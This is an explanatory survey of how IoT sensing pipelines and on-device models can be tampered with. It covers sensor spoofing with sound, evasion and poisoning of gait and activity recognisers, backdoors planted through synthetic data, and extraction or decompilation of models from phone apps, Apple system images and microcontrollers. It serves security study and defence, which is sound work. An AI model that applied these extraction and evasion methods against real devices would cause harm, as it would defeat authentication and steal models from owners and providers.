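# Security of IoT Sensing Pipelines: Tampering with On-Device Models and with Data in Transit

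## How a sensing pipeline works and where it can be altered

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of objects with sensors and a network connection, such as watches, thermostats, electricity meters and hospital monitors. A trained model interprets the raw measurements, and the user usually receives only the result, such as a step count, a health warning or an unlocked door. A sensing pipeline is the whole chain from sensor to device, network and server and back to the decision. Someone can change the decision by altering a reading, the model or the returned result, and each place where this is possible is a tampering point.

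A smartwatch that recognises its wearer by gait, or walking pattern, illustrates how a sensing pipeline works. People walk differently enough for motion sensors to tell many of them apart, so a device can confirm its owner without asking for a PIN. *Prayer-Gait-Auth* (2026), a study of authentication from the movements of Islamic prayer, reviews earlier work on such systems. Al-Naffakh and colleagues tested smartwatch gait recognition on 60 users, both within one day and across days. A more recent motion-based system, AMDFAuth, reached an equal-error rate of 0.94%, which is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the owner. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) describes a possible commercial version in which the wearer subscribes to an online service, the watch sends its motion data there,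 and a model on the provider's server authenticates the wearer.

### One reading, from the wrist to the server and back

The watch contains an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measure acceleration and rotation. A typical accelerometer has a microscopic mass on springs. When the wrist accelerates, the mass shifts and changes an electrical signal. If the springs have stiffness $k_s$, the mass is $m$ and the displacement is $d$, the acceleration is $a = -k_s d/m$. Because the chip infers acceleration from displacement, anything else that moves the mass also registers as motion. An amplifier enlarges the weak signal, a filter removes vibrations too fast to be real movement, and a converter samples the result at regular intervals and turns it into numbers.

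The device's processor then cuts the stream of numbers into windows. *WatchHAR* (Yeon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives typical sizes for an activity recogniser that runs entirely on an Apple Watch. Its motion detector takes six channels (three axes from each of two sensors) at 50 samples a second, in windows of three seconds, which makes 900 numbers per window. A new window begins with each sample, every 20 milliseconds, so each reading appears in 150 successive windows. Preprocessing puts the numbers on a common scale. If the watch holds a model, the model runs next. The motion detector takes 9.3 milliseconds.

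If the model runs elsewhere, the sensing device sends its readings by radio. *GaitFM* (2026), a gait-assessment model, runs on an iPhone in about 23 milliseconds, using the phone's own measurements and motion data sent over Bluetooth from earphones and a watch. In the cloud version of the gait lock, the phone, or a gateway that connects short-range radio to the internet, forwards the watch's readings. Many IoT systems do this with MQTT, a lightweight protocol in which devices publish messages to named topics on a server called the broker, which forwards them to each topic's subscribers. Here the subscriber is the authentication service. Its model returns a label or a score, and the service sends the result back to the watch, which unlocks or stays locked.

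Data also travels in the other direction, though less often, when manufacturers send devices new firmware (built-in software) and model files. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025), a study of pulse-based authentication on wrist-worn devices, proposes updating the model without a download. The watch would retrain it overnight, keep a copy of the previous weights, and return to them if the new model's confidence fell below, for example, 80% the next day. Whether a new model is downloaded or trained on the watch, it changes how later readings are interpreted.

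### Where designers put the model

A designer can run the model on the device (which here includes the paired phone), on a remote server, or partly on each.

Delay, privacy and coverage are the usual reasons for processing sensor data on the device. *StrikeWatch* (2025), a wrist-worn system that recognises a runner's heel strikes and responds with lights and sounds, rules out remote servers for all three reasons, since runners train outdoors where the connection may drop. Yeon and colleagues make the same case for construction workers, for whom a late warning may be useless. They also point out that most smartwatch systems still use the watch only to collect data and send it to a phone or desktop computer for processing.

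The main argument for running models in the cloud is computing power. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems*, note that devices, nearby edge servers and cloud servers can run models of different complexity, and that a simpler model's lower precision can waste material or cause delays in a factory. A provider that keeps its model in the cloud can also correct it once for all customers and never has to give them a copy. The precision argument has weakened for motion data. On a public dataset of 26 activities, Yeon and colleagues' watch model scored 92.34%, compared with 92.2% for an earlier system, with 47 times less computation.

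In a split design, the device runs a lightweight first stage and the server does the rest. The watch might run a small detector and send only the windows that contain walking, which saves battery and bandwidth. *WatchHAR* also uses two stages, with a lightweight motion detector that triggers a heavier classifier, but both run on the watch. Other split designs divide a single neural network, running its early layers on the device and sending their output to the server.

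Where the model runs also determines much of the security problem. According to *SoK*, a survey of on-device AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), shipping a model to users takes it outside the boundary that its developer controls. Anyone who owns the device can try to read the model out or change it. A cloud model stays inside that boundary, but every sensor reading must cross a network to reach it. A split design is partly exposed in both ways, because part of the model runs on the user's device and its intermediate results travel over the network.

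### Integrity, and the two properties beside it

Security engineers usually sort harms by the property an attacker violates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines integrity, in its glossary entry for *information security*, as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Confidentiality means respecting the authorised limits on who may see information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. An eavesdropper who collects the wearer's gait data breaches confidentiality. Someone who jams the watch's radio breaches availability, and someone who gets the service to accept a stranger's walk as the owner's breaches integrity.

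Tampering mainly affects integrity, and integrity failures are harder to notice than losses of availability. When the radio goes dead, the owner notices and types a PIN instead. When an altered reading produces a wrong answer, the answer looks like any other. In industry, Liu and colleagues note, tampered sensor data can lead a predictive-maintenance model to order the wrong repair, or none. Confidentiality still matters because an attacker who has copied a model can use the copy to work out which alterations to make.

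In machine learning, integrity has a slightly broader meaning. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, counts it as an integrity violation when an attacker forces a system to misperform and produce the predictions the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without changing the model.

### Evasion, backdoors and poisoning

Evasion means altering an input so that an unchanged model misclassifies it. For example, suppose a thief wears a stolen watch, and software slightly changes the motion data before they are sent to the cloud, so that the model labels the thief's walk as the owner's. Chathoth and Lee study essentially this scenario. They call the attack a backdoor and the small change a trigger, but their attacker never touches the model or its training data. NIST describes a backdoor attack as requiring control of both the training data and later inputs, so their attack is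 closer to evasion, and this report calls it that.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that a chosen trigger in the input activates. An activity recogniser with a backdoor would label sitting, walking and climbing stairs correctly for months, but report whatever the attacker had chosen when a particular motion pattern appeared. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes planting a backdoor through synthetic data. Real recordings from many kinds of user are scarce, so developers have reason to train on generated sensor data, and an attacker who influences the generator can use that data to plant the backdoor.

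Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. The simplest example in sensing is swapping labels. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) describes an attacker who labels some "sitting" recordings as "standing" and vice versa, choosing activities with similar motion patterns, so that the trained model confuses them. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can also poison a dataset without accessing it, by tampering with the sensors that supply it. The nightly retraining proposed for the pulse-reading watch would make this a constant concern, since the training set grows every day. The watch's rollback rule might not catch the poisoning, because it tests the model's confidence, and a model can be confident about the wrong person.

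The terms overlap. Poisoning is a route into the model and a backdoor is something left inside it, so one attack can be both.

### Deceiving the sensor itself

An attacker can leave the device, the network and the model alone and instead change the physical conditions around the sensor. *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, a 2020 survey by Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, gives the crude example of warming the air around a smart home's thermometer. Other attacks use signals that the sensor was never meant to pick up. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues played sound at accelerometers. Sound at the right pitch shakes the tiny mass on springs inside the sensor, and weaknesses in the amplifier or the filter let the false motion through. Of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, 75% gave false fluctuating readings that the researchers could bias, and 65% gave false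 steady readings that they could control. They also played a tone at a Fitbit One fitness tracker for about 40 minutes, and it counted 2,100 steps although nobody had walked.

This differs from altering data because every number in the tracker was exactly what the sensor put out, and nobody changed a stored value or a message in transit. The false steps would have reached the server intact even with encryption and digital signatures, which protect a reading only once it exists. By the glossary's definition of integrity, it is hard to say that anyone improperly modified information. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor weaknesses, uses a definition made for sensors, under which a measurement has integrity only if it correctly reflects the physical quantity. The tracker failed by that standard.

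It is less certain how well such attacks work in practice. Xiao and colleagues found that the longest demonstrated range for sound against motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors was 7.7 metres, generally with an amplifier too bulky to hide easily, and they warn that researchers tend to pick threat models that favour success. Trippel and colleagues assumed the attacker could study an identical device beforehand. Faking a step count is also easier than faking an identity, because a pedometer only has to register something rhythmic, while a gait model compares a whole pattern, often across six channels, with that of one person. Trippel and colleagues made single channels trace out chosen shapes, including the word "WALNUT", but they did not imitate anyone's walk.

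### The tampering points in order, and what each requires

The table follows the reading along the chain and ends with the update channel.

| Tampering point | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor's surroundings | The physical signal that reaches the sensor | Proximity |
| Sensor circuitry | The hardware, before sale or during repair | A place in the supply chain |
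| Device software and preprocessing | Digitised readings | Possession of the device, or malicious code on it |
| On-device model | Stored weights or structure | Possession of the device, or control of the app that carries the model |
| Radio link | Readings on their way to the phone or gateway | Radio range and a poorly protected link |
| Phone or gateway | Readings before it forwards them | Possession, or malicious code on it |
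| Broker | Messages published to a topic | Network access, and an account unless the broker demands none |
| Cloud model | The model or its training data | Inside access, or a way to contribute training data |
| Returned decision | The answer sent to the device | A network position, or control of the receiving device |
| Update channel | Firmware or model files | The publisher's credentials, or a device that installs files without checking them |

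Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a supply-chain attack in *SenTrojan* by hiding small changes in the analog circuits of 14 sensors. The changes had no noticeable effect until a particular physical signal arrived, and the signal worked more than 95% of the time on average. Such an attacker needs access during design, manufacture, assembly or maintenance, and later a way to get the signal to the sensor.

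Possession covers two situations. An attacker who buys the same model of watch can take it apart and learn from it without ever coming near the victim. Changing what happens on the victim's own watch is harder. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They rate attacks on the stored model as often more practical, because attackers can work on their own installation, and they treat control of the inputs as a strong assumption, because users normally control what their phones record. That assumption is more reasonable when the attacker is wearing the watch, as with a thief trying to pass authentication on a stolen watch or an owner who wants a step count for a rewards scheme.

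Many attacks need more than one kind of access. Chathoth and Lee's attacker must be able to change readings before they leave the device, and also to submit inputs to the cloud model and see its answers. In practice, an ordinary customer account probably provides the second kind of access. This query access lets the attacker learn how the model responds, but not change the model or anyone else's readings. The labels white-box and black-box describe how much the attacker knows about the model's internals, which is separate from which parts of the pipeline the attacker can reach. Attacking through the update channel requires the most initial access, because the attacker needs the publisher's credentials or a device that doesn't check updates properly. However, a false update sent with those credentials could reach every watch that accepts the publisher's updates.

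## White-box, grey-box and black-box attacks defined

The current official definitions of white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy mentioned above. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture (how the model's layers fit together) and the hyperparameters (settings the developer chose before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send inputs to the model and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. They might know the architecture but not the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), have data that resembles the training set, or know how the system turns raw data into the model's input. In a sensing pipeline, knowledge of this preprocessing would include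 the window length and how the device scales the readings.

The boundary between white-box and grey-box attacks is blurry. Someone who copies the model file from a smartwatch gets the weights but not the recordings used to train the model, which makes them a grey-box attacker under the general definition. Vassilev and colleagues, however, count an evasion attack as white-box if the attacker has the architecture and the weights. This looser rule makes sense because a trained model's output for a given input depends only on those two things, so the attacker has little need for the recordings.

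### Query access

Black-box attackers differ in how much they can learn by querying the model. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them partly by whether the attacker can query the target before the real attempt, and by how much each answer reveals. The model may return only a label, scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for all of them. A lock that recognises its owner's gait reveals only a label when it opens or stays shut. If it also returned a score, such as 0.43 for "owner", the attacker could tell from a rise in the score that a change to the data had helped, even while the lock stayed shut.

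Some attackers get no answers from the model before their one real attempt, while others can query it without limit. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of the processor that other software cannot read. This is still a black-box attacker, even though they own the device the model runs on.

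Only rough figures exist for how much access outsiders have in practice. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in many industries. Only 4.1% reported a model that outsiders could both inspect and send inputs to, the conditions for white-box evasion. The share was 34.6% for models that outsiders could send inputs to, whether or not they could inspect them. Query limits tended towards the extremes, with 36.5% of respondents allowing no queries, about 16% allowing fewer than 100, and about 16% setting no limit. Eight of the 11 black-box evasion papers in their comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Respondents described the access their companies give, so the 4.1% may miss models that a determined customer could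 extract from an app.

### How IoT surveys use the terms

Surveys of IoT security use the same three terms, but not always in the same sense. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* (2024) follows NIST in distinguishing full, partial and no knowledge, but then treats all attacks on deployed models as black-box because it assumes the attacker sees only outputs. That assumption suits the models it covers, which detect intrusions and malware or identify devices on a network. It doesn't suit a model deployed on a watch, because the customer has physical possession of the device. The review also lists querying and transfer (explained below) as capabilities.

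Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in 6G Network-Assisted IoT Systems*, describe a black-box attacker as someone who tries to rebuild a mirror copy of the model from its inputs and outputs. Read strictly, this excludes attackers who query the model without copying it, although the survey later classes such methods as black-box. Chathoth and Lee use the term to mean query access without the weights. Readers of IoT papers therefore need to check what a "black-box" attacker could see.

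### Evasion as a formula

Let $x$ be one window of readings. For the watch described earlier, that is 900 numbers. Let $f(x)$ be the model's label and $c(x)$ the true one. In the notation of Suya and colleagues, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that satisfies

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq c(x).$$

In an untargeted attack, the altered input $x'$ must get any wrong answer, and the size of the change must stay within a budget $\epsilon$. In a targeted attack, the change has the same budget, but the model must output a particular label $\hat{y}$ that the attacker wants, so $f(x') = \hat{y}$. The two versions are the same for a thief attacking a lock that can only answer "owner" or "stranger", but the targeted version is harder against an activity recogniser with 26 labels.

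The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p = \infty$, size is the largest change to any single number. With $p = 2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 900 numbers shift by 0.01, the size is 0.01 with $p = \infty$ and 0.3 with $p = 2$. Some researchers set no fixed budget and look for the smallest $\delta$ that works. Chathoth and Lee do something similar by adding a penalty of $\lambda\|\delta\|^2$ to the quantity their attack minimises, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to size relative to success.

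The budget comes from work on images, where a small $\delta$ means that a person would still see the same picture. People rarely look at accelerometer traces, so the budget needs a different justification for sensor data. Chathoth and Lee's reason is that a provider might detect large changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) objects that real adversaries don't have to keep their changes imperceptible. The budget is therefore partly a research convention, and it excludes some of the simplest ways to tamper with a reading.

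### Why the weights help

A neural network is a series of simple calculations, so anyone who has the weights can work backwards from the output to find how much the "owner" score would rise if each of the 900 inputs rose slightly. Those 900 slopes are the gradient, and a single backward pass computes them all. The attacker changes every input a little in the direction that raises the score, recalculates, and repeats until the answer changes. This all happens on the attacker's own computer, so the provider sees no failed attempts.

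Knowing the slopes also lets the attacker keep $\delta$ small, because many tiny changes add up when they all move the score the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score were a weighted sum with every slope either 0.5 or −0.5. Shifting each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would add 900 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 4.5 to it. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.15.

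An attacker who sees scores but not weights can estimate the slopes by querying the model. Changing one input value at a time would take about 900 queries for a single step. Better methods change many values at once, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries in total. The task is harder for an attacker who sees only labels, because most small changes don't alter the label. According to Suya and colleagues, label-only attacks usually start with an input that already gets the wanted answer and then move it closer to the original. For a gait lock, the starting input would have to be something like a recording of the owner's walk.

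An attacker can have the model file and still be unable to calculate its gradients. TensorFlow Lite, a common format for models in phone apps, runs a model forwards but offers no way to calculate them. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that converts such files into a format that does. For models from Android apps, attacks on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier attacks through stand-in models, and used perturbations a hundred times smaller. The gap depends on how good the stand-ins were, and Zhou and colleagues stress that close matches are hard to find.

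### Surrogate models and transfer

When the target's weights are secret, the attacker can use a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker can inspect. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient in place of the target's to find a perturbation $\delta$ that fools the surrogate, then tries the same altered input on the target. The attack transfers if that input also fools the target. With a surrogate, the attacker can also avoid most queries to the target.

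Attackers can train a surrogate on the target's answers to their queries, or on similar data without querying the target. Developers of phone apps often build on public models, so an attacker can also identify the public model behind an app and build a close copy. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that does this, and it worked on 38 of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted public models. Some attacks combine surrogates with queries, either by refining the surrogate's $\delta$ against the target or by using the target's answers to improve the surrogate.

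Attacks transfer between models because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between their labels. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that identifies two main factors, the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the surrogate. Suya and colleagues emphasise how similar the surrogate is to the target, at least near the boundary that the attacker wants to cross. This suggests that activity recognisers are easier targets than gait locks, because public recordings of people walking and sitting are enough to train a surrogate recogniser, while a surrogate for someone's gait lock would have to capture how that one person walks.

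### Knowledge and capability

Grosse and colleagues distinguish an attacker's knowledge, which is what the attacker knows or has access to, from the attacker's capability, which is what the attacker can alter. The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe only knowledge, so they don't indicate whether the attacker can deliver an altered input.

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities of attackers on predictive models. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code of the learning algorithm. The fifth, label limit, is whether the attacker can also choose the labels of the training data. The sixth is query access, although it gives the attacker knowledge rather than control. The argument is easier to follow if query access counts as knowledge and capability means only the ability to change an input, a model or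 a running process.

Huang and colleagues divide attackers on phone-based AI along nearly the same lines.

| Adversary | What the attacker can reach | What the attacker may know |
|---|---|---|
| Input-level | The data given to the model at the time of use, with the model and the device unchanged | The task and the type of input; in stronger versions, the structure and weights as well |
| Model-level | The stored model file, to copy it or to change its weights or structure | Common file formats and the ways in which apps load models |
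| Execution-level | The running process, to observe it or interfere with it | How the device loads the model, allocates memory and divides the work between processors |

These levels sort attackers by where they act, so an input-level attacker can be white-box, grey-box or black-box. Access at one level can also help an attack at another. An attacker can read the model file on a watch they own, which is model-level access, and then use that knowledge to alter inputs on someone else's. Huang and colleagues consider execution-level attacks practical on the attacker's own device but much more demanding against another person's phone while it is running. Because they study phones and leave out attacks that concern only the cloud, they have no level for someone who alters a reading between the phone and the server. That person changes the cloud model's input, as an input-level attacker does.

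### Two attackers compared

An attacker who has copied every weight of the gait model in a particular brand of watch is fully white-box, and can calculate exactly which $\delta$ would make their own walk pass as a given owner's. But the victim's watch reads its own sensors, so an attacker who has no software on it and cannot get near it cannot change any of its decisions. Copying the weights breaches the model's confidentiality but does not affect the pipeline's integrity.

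The pipeline is safe only while attackers cannot alter its input, which includes the physical world in front of the sensor. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and others who put stickers on road signs, in both cases without touching any data. An attacker with the weights can also wait for a later chance to alter the data. One chance may be enough, and what the attacker learned applies to every watch that runs the same model.

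The opposite attacker controls the phone that forwards the readings and can rewrite every number, but has never seen the model or any of its answers. They could only guess at a small $\delta$. If they have an old recording of the owner walking, though, they can send that instead, and a service that doesn't check whether readings are fresh will accept it. Knowing the model would not help with this attack. In the formula, $\delta$ is then the difference between the two walks, which is far over any reasonable budget. This is not evasion in the strict sense, because the model correctly identifies the walk in the false data it receives.

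So complete knowledge isn't enough to defeat the lock, and the attacker who can defeat it has no knowledge. Knowledge helps only once the attacker has some capability, and it matters most when the attacker wants to make small changes or has no genuine recording to send. Chathoth and Lee's attacker, for example, uses the model's answers to keep the changes small.

### Whether real intruders fit the categories

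Critics say the three categories fit researchers better than intruders. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers get past AI systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial attacks. In one of their cases, they found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The phishers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues recount that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, with people using masks, deepfakes and pictures of others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, repeats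 that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and adds that blind changes require neither knowledge of the model nor queries.

This is good evidence that simple methods are common but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are absent. The phishing samples were ones the detector was already unsure about, so they would not have included an attack that made the detector confidently wrong. None of the cases involves motion data or a watch. An intruder trying to fool a network detector would usually have no copy of it, whereas a watch owner has the model if the manufacturer put it on the watch.

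The categories are also useful whatever intruders currently do. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box analysis as a test against the worst case, and they point to a long record of defences that looked sound until someone tried a stronger attack. One group designed attacks around 13 published defences and got past all of them. A defence that works only while the weights stay secret is a poor choice for a model that ships to every customer. But a white-box test alone is too narrow, because a gait model that resisted every bounded $\delta$ would still accept the owner's recorded walk. Apruzzese and colleagues ask researchers to state precisely what an attacker can do and what it would cost. For a sensing pipeline, that means specifying which readings the attacker can change and how much of the model they can see.

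## Reading a model out of a device

How much of a model an attacker can see depends first on the form in which the manufacturer ships it. On a phone, the model is usually a file inside the app that describes the network's layers and connections and stores the weights as arrays of numbers. Huang and colleagues list the common formats, which include LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), Apple's Core ML and ExecuTorch. These formats are public so that any developer can use them, which means an attacker who finds an unprotected file can generally open it with ordinary developer tools.

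Small sensing devices often have no apps. The manufacturer builds the model into the firmware, sometimes as a block of numbers that a small interpreter reads and sometimes as machine code. A deep learning compiler, such as TVM or GLOW, produces that machine code by turning each layer into a function for a particular chip. The compiled version runs faster and no longer contains a readable list of layers.

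A device has to load a model to use it. If an app stores its model encrypted, it must decrypt the model first, which leaves the weights unencrypted in working memory. Running the model also takes time, draws power and fills the processor's caches in measurable patterns that depend on the model's layers.

### Four routes to a model

Static analysis means examining an app or firmware image without running it. If the manufacturer publishes its software for download, the attacker doesn't need the device. In observation at run time, the attacker runs the software on a device they control and copies the model from memory once the software has decrypted it. A side channel is an unintended effect of the computation, such as its timing or power use, from which the attacker infers what the processor is doing. With repeated queries, the attacker trains a surrogate on the model's answers to many inputs,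 without access to the model's file or memory.

Static analysis and run-time observation can give the attacker the exact weights, while queries give only an imitation. Side channels usually reveal the architecture, which makes the imitation better. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such attacks. One used the timing of a shared cache to recover a network's architecture and the size of its input images, which made later extraction up to 5.8 times more effective than extraction without that information. The other timed the operations of compiled models on a phone's graphics chip. It identified the architecture with 100% accuracy when the compiler's optimisation level was fixed. It still reached 97.2% when the developer had disguised the operations' names, because renaming an operation doesn't change how long it takes.

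### Audits of phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021), an early large audit of Android apps, found that 41% of the apps with machine-learning models did nothing to protect them, so anyone could copy the models out of the app package. Simple run-time observation still recovered the models from 66% of the apps that used some protection.

Later audits were larger or more automated. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that Nayan and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. The simplest method, taking models straight from the app packages, succeeded for 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of unique ones. Many apps ship copies of the same public model, so the lower figure better reflects how developers treat their own models. Nayan and colleagues had much less success with memory and side-channel techniques, which worked in a test set-up but often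 failed on real apps.

DeMistify, another 2024 project, lets an attacker use a copied model without understanding it. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the tool finds the model in an app, identifies the smallest part of the app's code needed to run it, and generates scripts that call that code. Because the app's own code runs the model, encryption, code obfuscation and licence checks give little protection. The tool reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 top apps (82.73%). The attacker can then query the model as often as they like on their own device without seeing its weights.

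These percentages don't form a trend, because Sun and colleagues counted apps, Nayan and colleagues counted models, and the DeMistify figure measures reuse. They also all come from phone apps, which are easy to collect in bulk, whereas auditing firmware requires finding and unpacking a separate image for each product.

### Apple's system models

Apple controls both the hardware and the operating systems of its devices, so it might be able to hide its models better than app developers do. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the models that ship inside those operating systems, which sort text messages, predict battery charging and listen for the Siri wake word, among other things. The researchers collected 1,137 items from six system images for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs, and from an old iPhone and a virtual one. The items include complete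 models, compiled bundles and loose weight files. Many are the same model on different platforms, so the number of distinct models is far smaller.

Agyemang and colleagues found readable parameters in 368 items, about a third. For a compiled bundle, their software sampled up to 64 KiB from each weight file and checked whether the bytes made sense as ordinary decimal numbers. They call 368 a lower bound because the check can miss weights that Apple has stored in a compressed format. But the check can also overcount, because it accepts samples in which every number is the same. Of the 281 weight files counted as readable, 43 passed on such samples. Without those 43, the amount of readable data falls from 370 to 177 MiB.

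Apple's devices run models as compiled bundles, for which no public decompiler exists. Agyemang and colleagues examined 855 bundles and rebuilt 155 of them into packages that load and make predictions with Apple's standard desktop tools. Of the other 700, 566 held no program text to rebuild but still ran through Apple's own software, so those models could be used without being converted.

An attacker can learn more than the weights from the recovered material. The researchers obtained the exact arrangement of layers in the Siri wake-word detector. They also found a settings file containing the threshold score, 0.85, above which the US-English message filter labels a text as promotional. However, they never found the component that converts US-English messages into the filter's numerical input, and had to substitute their own. An attacker who wants to reproduce a sensing pipeline needs the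 preprocessing as well as the weights, and the two may not be in the same place.

Most of this work requires no special access, because Apple distributes its system images publicly. The researchers examined no Apple Watch software, so their census doesn't cover how Apple stores models on its watches. They reported a crash on loading one model and two leaks of internal identifiers to Apple, which declined all three reports, saying the issues did not cross a security boundary. None of the reports concerned the readable weights, so Apple's position on those is unknown. Apple protects its system files against changes, but this doesn't keep them secret.

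### Whether compiling a model hides it

For years, attackers seemed unable to compute the gradient of a model in its deployed form. The conversion tool by Zhou and colleagues made this possible for most TensorFlow Lite files. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the tool converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. But a TensorFlow Lite file still lists its layers. A model is harder to recover from machine code, because a compiler merges neighbouring layers into one function, discards their names and rearranges the weights in memory to suit the chip.

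*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a decompiler that reverses these steps. It first runs a general-purpose decompiler on the executable and collects each function's code and the dimensions of its inputs and outputs. A large language model then uses the code to identify each function's operation, such as a convolution, which slides a small filter along the data. Next, the tool runs the executable and monitors memory to find where the weights lie and which function's output feeds which other function. Any input works for this step, because every input passes through the whole network. Finally, the tool rebuilds the model in a standard format that supports gradients.

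Li and colleagues tested the tool on 96 executables compiled from 12 common models. It recovered nearly identical models from the 88 non-quantised executables, and their accuracy matched the originals' once the tool had corrected its errors. It recognised operation types correctly 99.22% of the time for TVM and 97.62% for GLOW. The attacker in these tests could extract the whole executable, run it and watch its memory, but knew nothing about the architecture or the compiler version. All 12 models have well-known designs, so the results may be somewhat worse on an unusual custom network.

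Li and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence for BTD, an earlier decompiler that had learned to recognise operations from examples. For TVM, 57.9% of its training examples also appeared in its test set. After they separated the two sets, BTD performed poorly on compiler versions it hadn't been trained on. Compiling a model therefore gave more protection against the earlier tools than their published scores suggested, though that protection has since shrunk considerably.

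Compiled models for small devices are often also quantised, meaning that the developer has replaced decimal weights with small integers. In the usual 8-bit version, the device stores an integer $q$ between −128 and 127 for each weight, and many weights share one scale $s$, so that the original weight is approximately

$$w \approx s \, q.$$

With a scale of 0.02, for example, the device stores a weight of 0.137 as 7 and uses it as 0.14. An attacker who reads both the stored integer $q$ and the scale $s$ knows each original weight to within 0.01, so rounding hides very little.

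Rounding the values that pass between layers causes more trouble for an attacker. If the scale is 0.1, values of 0.32 and 0.34 both become 0.3, and 0.36 becomes 0.4. The graph of this function is a staircase, with a slope that is zero on each step and undefined at the edges. An attacker who calculates the exact gradient therefore usually gets only zeros, which don't show which way to change the input. This is the technical basis for the belief that quantised models resist white-box attacks.

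NeuroDeX removes the steps in a quantised model's output by converting its integers back to decimals, which it fits using a small amount of training data. The rebuilt model has ordinary gradients but matches the original less closely. Across the study's eight quantised executables, the rebuilt models averaged 72% accuracy counting only the top answer and 86% counting any of the top five. These copies are far from perfect, but an attacker who wants gradients only needs a model with similar boundaries between its labels.

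Tsiatsikas and colleagues conclude that compiling is pointless once an attacker has gradients. That is true, but it doesn't show how often attackers obtain them. Li and colleagues say, more carefully, that machine code reduces the risk of theft compared with shipping an open file. Compiling still means the attacker needs time and skill, and quantising lowers the quality of the copy, but neither makes it safe to assume that a determined customer can't calculate gradients.

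### Locked memory and repeated queries

Microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers in many sensors, often have a setting that stops outsiders from reading the firmware through the debugging port. If this protection holds, an attacker has no firmware to analyze statically. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a usable substitute for the model without reading any firmware.

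The attacker has the device for a few hours and can connect to the wires between the sensor and the chip. A second microcontroller imitates the sensor, feeds in chosen images and reads the answer from one of the chip's output pins, which a doorbell, for example, would use to signal that its camera had detected a person. The attacker sees labels but not scores, and knows in advance that the model uses 8-bit integers. The researchers sent 50,000 images this way and used the answers to train a larger, non-quantised surrogate.

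One target model sorts pictures into ten kinds of object, and the other detects whether a person is present. The surrogates agreed with the object classifier on 82.7% to 83.8% of images and with the person detector on 79.4% to 82.1%. From 1,000 measured queries on each of three commercial boards, the researchers calculated that the querying would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours. On the fastest board, the camera's rate of 30 frames a second limited the speed of querying.

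The researchers tested the surrogates by calculating perturbations on them and running the altered images through the target models. The object classifier's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%. The person detector was harder to fool, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 73.4% at worst. The detector has only two possible outputs, so there is a single decision boundary to cross, and a yes-or-no answer also gives the surrogate less to learn from.

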